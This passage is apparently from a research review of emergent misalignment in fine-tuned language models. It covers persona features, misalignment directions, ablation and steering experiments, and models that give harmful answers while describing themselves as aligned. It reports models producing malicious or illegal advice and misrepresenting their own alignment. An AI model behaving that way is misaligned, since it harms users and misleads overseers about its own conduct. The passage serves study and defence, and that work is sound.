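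The nearest exception is *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses datasets on power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility. To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained neural networks to compress the activations into a smaller space. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two points, under a learned measure of distance, by the straight-line distance in the compressed space. They interpret ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry, but the ratio also depends on scale. If compression shrinks every distance in a flat space to a third, every ratio is 3. The learned measure also lengthens distances where the networks' outputs differ, which may happen only because there is little data there.

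Raval and colleagues steer by mapping activations into a space of quadratic or cubic features, taking a straight step there, and mapping the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. They report that this steered two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, more effectively than linear steering. But the method is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, and its step depends on the activation it starts from, so it could do better even if power-seeking has no curved representation.

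A test for honesty like the one for weekdays would need answers that vary in their degree of honesty, perhaps from full disclosure through omission and misleading hints to an outright lie. Researchers could average the activations for each degree, then steer a model from one extreme to the other along two paths, a straight line and a path through the averages. If only the path through the averages produced the intermediate kinds of answer in order, that would be evidence against describing honesty as a single direction.

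## What fine-tuned models show about misalignment

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for dictators, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone did not cause the effect.

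Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare matched models. They can fine-tune two copies of a model on the same requests for the same number of steps, one with harmful answers and the other with good ones. Often only the copy trained on harmful answers becomes broadly misaligned. Because the requests are the same, a difference between the copies' activations is unlikely to come from the topic of the training data. Both copies keep the original model's activation coordinates, so directions found in one can be compared directly with directions found in the other.

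To measure misalignment, researchers ask a model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the most common rule, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. These scores measure a harmful persona, which is one of the narrower stand-ins for alignment. The results also depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

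### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a large collection of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The vector b is the same for every activation, the d's are directions, and the a's are their strengths, almost all of which are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction together with its strength. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder trains without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

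The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average strength increased after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Steering away from these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

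The most effective one was a feature that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". Among pretraining texts, quotations from morally dubious characters activated it most, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain. The increase in its strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably stronger with only 5% bad examples, although the model did not yet give misaligned answers.

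Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their view, fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes such outputs more likely, but the same character also behaves badly in other contexts.

The method guarantees part of the result, because Wang and colleagues kept features that caused misalignment and ranked them using some of the same models that the toxic persona feature then separated. The more informative findings are that the same features recurred across datasets and that a single misaligned model was enough to rank the most relevant ones at the top.

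The toxic persona was only one of several features involved. Many of the others represented kinds of sarcasm, and their directions were more similar than random ones but clearly distinct. Obviously bad advice strengthened two of the sarcasm features, while subtly bad advice strengthened a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. A single misalignment rate doesn't show these differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured 8 harmful behaviours in 8 models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

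### Where persona features may come from

If persona features exist before fine-tuning, some pretraining texts must have produced them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such texts using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on good or bad advice about medicine, law or security, and compared the strengths of its features. They then selected 25 to 39 of the most changed features in each model, choosing those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment.

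About a fifth of these features caused misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features chosen at random from the same list of large changes had almost no effect. The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect in steering, so comparing activations alone would not have identified the causes.

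Vetter and colleagues then measured how strongly a million web documents activated 23 of the effective features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of coercion and control. Mocking texts on many different topics activated the features related to sarcasm. The web documents were a substitute for the models' pretraining data, which are not public, so the results do not show which texts created the features.

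Fine-tuning on documents of this kind rarely made a model misaligned. With lightly edited human-written documents, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent answers, when it was fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote based on the same documents. Questions and answers based on random documents produced only 4.0% under the same settings. The content therefore matters, but so does its presentation as an assistant's reply, or perhaps the style of model-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role.

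### Movement towards misalignment and general drift

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by undoing a model's earlier training as an assistant. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt separate this general loss of assistant training from movement towards a specific persona. They fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and trained matching models on secure answers to the same requests.

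They also compared two training methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank, which was 32 in the main experiments, limits how many independent directions the correction can use.

The misalignment direction P is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned answers, in models that had become misaligned under LoRA. The drift Δ is a fine-tuned model's mean activation on a fixed set of texts minus its parent's. The cosine between Δ and P is positive if fine-tuning moved the model towards misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured general drift by the cosine between Δ and a post-training axis, which runs from the base model to the instruct model. The table gives the results for one training run of each kind.

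| Fine-tuned instruct model | Cosine with post-training axis | Cosine with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −0.75 | 0.11 | 4.75% |
| LoRA, secure code | −0.78 | 0.00 | 0.25% |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.80 | −0.05 | 0.25% |

All four models drifted back towards the base model, but only one became noticeably misaligned, and it was the only one that moved towards P. The post-training axis and P are nearly perpendicular. Loss of refusal does not explain the misalignment either, because training on secure code moved the LoRA model further against the refusal direction than training on insecure code did.

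Movement towards misalignment accounts for only about 1% (0.11²) of the drift's squared length, while the post-training axis accounts for more than half. The drift's cosine of 0.11 with the misalignment direction is still about eight standard deviations from chance in this model's 5,120 dimensions.

Whether the movement is positive also depends on the texts used to measure it. The figures in the table come from the same answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to estimate P. They repeated the measurement on 200 answers that the original instruct model had given to twenty other questions. For the instruct model trained on insecure code, the cosine fell from 0.11 to −0.04 with LoRA and from −0.10 to −0.21 with full fine-tuning. In the models that started from the base version, LoRA stayed positive and full fine-tuning stayed negative. The second set of texts therefore doesn't support the claim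 that LoRA moves the instruct model towards misalignment, but LoRA still ends up higher than full fine-tuning on both sets. Models trained on insecure code also still had higher cosines than those trained on secure code, so comparing matched models is safer than relying on the sign of one cosine.

The difference between the training methods reappeared in three of four further runs. In the fourth, insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers with either method. Across all four runs, insecure code produced an average of 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA's small correction has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses an existing persona. Bad medical advice produced similar rates with both methods, 25% with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning, so the effect of the method depends on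 the data.

### Adding and removing a misalignment direction

To test whether P can cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt added it to models that had never been trained on insecure code. They added a direction from a fine-tuned instruct model to the original base model, and a direction from a fine-tuned base model to an instruct model trained on secure code. Each source and recipient shared only their pretraining. Over three training runs, 2.83% of the recipients' answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length, or roughly 23 answers against 9 out of 800 per condition. On twenty questions not used to estimate P, 6.3% of the base model's answers were misaligned when P was added, compared with 3.4% for a random direction.

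Removing a direction requires a model that is more misaligned to begin with, so Drake and Eberstadt used an instruct model given full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Ablating this model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. About half of the misalignment therefore did not depend on the misalignment direction in the layers they changed. Ablating it at every layer reduced the rate to 3% but made the answers less coherent.

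Drake and Eberstadt built a second vector without using any fine-tuned model. Following a method from Chen and colleagues (2025), they gave the instruct model system prompts that called for an evil or an ethical character, then took the difference between the average activations for each. The cosine similarity between this persona vector and P was 0.35 to 0.55, but only 0.07 to 0.17 after whitening, which gives less weight to axes along which all activations vary a lot.

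In the original instruct model, the persona vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned, whereas P, at the same length, produced none in 800. However, ablating the persona vector did not reduce misalignment in the medical model, where the rate was 27% compared with 21% without any intervention. This test was weak because the vector had its largest effect in the last layer, where ablation acts directly on the output. But there is similar evidence in the weights. LoRA training on insecure code changed them 3.7 times as much along P as chance would predict, and at most 1.5 times as much along the persona vector. A vector can therefore make a model misaligned without being the one that fine-tuning used, just as different honesty vectors can steer a model equally well.

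Experiments that intervene during training appear to conflict. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed it from the activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training data taught, so the model may have learned little from that data. Drake and Eberstadt's result was more selective. When they ablated P during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still wrote insecure code almost as often as it did when they ablated a random direction.

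In full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by contrast, steering away from the misalignment direction raised the misalignment rate from 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal to the training data. They think the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code but part of the full solution for learning bad medical advice, so training on the medical data compensates for the steering against it.

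The type of intervention may also be responsible. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which the weights can learn to cancel. If a researcher subtracts 4 units during training and the weights learn to add 4, those 4 units remain once the steering stops. Ablation removes whatever the weights add along the direction, so they cannot compensate this way. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction only for code and subtracted it only for medical advice, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

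### Harmful behaviour and self-description

A model that gives harmful answers does not always identify as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the legal and security models were given each test question ten times, they produced at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B split into the same two groups, though less sharply.

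In a preliminary analysis of the Qwen models, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions at every eighth layer, each as a difference of means. The behaviour direction runs from harmless to harmful answers. The self-assessment direction runs from answers in which the model rates itself as aligned to answers in which it rates itself as misaligned. The cosine between the two directions was close to zero in every model, and probes for one did not reliably detect the other.

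Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this separation could explain how a harmful model can describe itself as aligned. The separation cannot explain why only some models do so, because the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the models whose behaviour and self-descriptions agreed. The directions also come from very different texts, the behaviour direction from answers to questions about stereotypes and dangerous advice, and the self-assessment direction from ratings and from choices between words such as "good" and "evil". Probes for self-assessment were already accurate by layer 8, as we would expect if they mostly detected the words of the answer.

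Both kinds of direction were somewhat similar across models. The behaviour directions of the financial, sports and medical models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. The medical model's behaviour direction was also similar to those of the legal and security models (0.70 to 0.72), even though its self-descriptions differed from theirs. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because every model answered the same 350, and the same questions may have tended to provoke harmful answers from each model.

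Cosines between the models' self-assessment directions ranged from 0.13 (financial and insecure-code) to 0.89 (legal and security). Self-assessment probes still transferred between models even better than behaviour probes did, which is further evidence that an ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer.

### One shared direction or a partly shared subspace

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that different harmful datasets produce nearly the same misalignment direction, because most of the cosines between their fine-tuned models' directions were above 0.8. Nadaf also found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 by chance.

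The agreement may extend to the parts of the network that produce the direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards that fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models. If the top fives were random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand.

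Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for financial advice, and from 42% to 11% for sports advice. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the rates were 34%, 55% and 43%. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Transferring them from one model to another restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own outputs had on its preference for misaligned answers.

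These tests used only nine questions, with 16 answers per question in each condition. The medical model wrote all the example answers that defined the directions, which may have made the three models look more alike. All three started from the same weights, so heads at the same position had similar functions before fine-tuning. The experiment gives good evidence that these three models share components, but it did not include a model trained on code.

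*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction depends heavily on whether the training data is code. In models from the Qwen and Olmo families, the direction from bad medical advice was similar to the one from bad financial advice, but almost perpendicular to the one from insecure code. Rewriting the medical advice as code also changed its direction considerably. The table compares the cosines between these directions with some from Drake and Eberstadt.

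| Fine-tuning data | Study | Ordinary cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Li and colleagues (Olmo) | 0.77 | Not reported |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Li and colleagues (Olmo) | −0.04 | Not reported |
| Medical advice and its version as code | Li and colleagues (Qwen) | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Financial and sports advice | Drake and Eberstadt (Qwen) | 0.57 | 0.04 |
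| Insecure code and medical advice | Drake and Eberstadt (Qwen) | Not reported | 0.27 |
| Insecure code, in base and instruct models | Drake and Eberstadt (Qwen) | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. They tested 822 questions and found that the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that training and test questions with similar activations tended to shift in similar ways after fine-tuning. On average, datasets in code format produced about half as much misalignment as the same content in chat format, perhaps because open questions resemble requests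 for advice more than coding tasks.

Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines are low even between different kinds of advice. Across all six pairs of the four topics (code, medicine, finance and sports), they ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, and five were 0.12 or lower. Random variation between runs does not explain the low values, because directions from repeated training on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, but nobody has measured this variation for the other three topics. Changing the starting model can alter the direction about as much as changing the topic. The directions from the base and instruct models had a cosine of 0.31 after training on the same code, close to the highest value between topics, 0.27 for code and medicine.

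The fall in cosine from 0.57 to 0.04 after whitening for financial and sports advice shows that most of their apparent similarity lies along axes where all activations vary a lot, so it would be a mistake to treat that similarity as a specific misaligned persona. But ablation acts on unwhitened activations, so its effect depends on the ordinary cosine. If two directions have a cosine of c, removing one reduces a shift along the other by a fraction c², which is 64% for a cosine of 0.8 and 9% for a cosine of 0.3.

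Ablation across topics fits this pattern. Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment by ablating a direction from another fine-tuned version of the same model. Drake and Eberstadt could not reduce misalignment in their medical model by ablating the direction from insecure code. When Li and colleagues tried the same combination in Olmo, misalignment increased. The cosine of −0.04 explains why misalignment did not fall, but it does not explain the increase.

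The training method may also affect how similar the directions are. Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from a LoRA model and the other three from full fine-tuning. They argue that this did not determine their results, because the most similar pair combined the two methods, while financial and sports advice used the same method and had almost no overlap after whitening. But full fine-tuning could still make all the directions less alike. For financial and sports advice in the same Qwen model, Weckauff and colleagues found an ordinary cosine of at least 0.65 using LoRA, while Drake and Eberstadt found 0.57 using full fine-tuning. The two studies also used different layers and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

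A partly shared subspace explains more of the evidence than a single direction does. Datasets of bad advice produce similar directions by the usual measure, and interventions often transfer between them, but insecure code does not fit this pattern. Nadaf found partial overlap even before fine-tuning. In this experiment, Qwen read the same replies after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. The average overlap between topics was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.001. Subspaces for formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap alone does not identify a misaligned persona. But most of what the persona subspaces shared lay outside what the style subspaces shared.

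The features in GPT-4o suggest how such a subspace could arise. Suppose every harmful dataset strengthens the toxic persona, but one also strengthens sarcasm and another understatement. If the three features are perpendicular and the persona is twice as strong as the others, the two models' directions are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the persona is half as strong as the others, the directions are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the cosine is 0.2. Two misaligned models can therefore share a cause even when the cosine between their directions is low.
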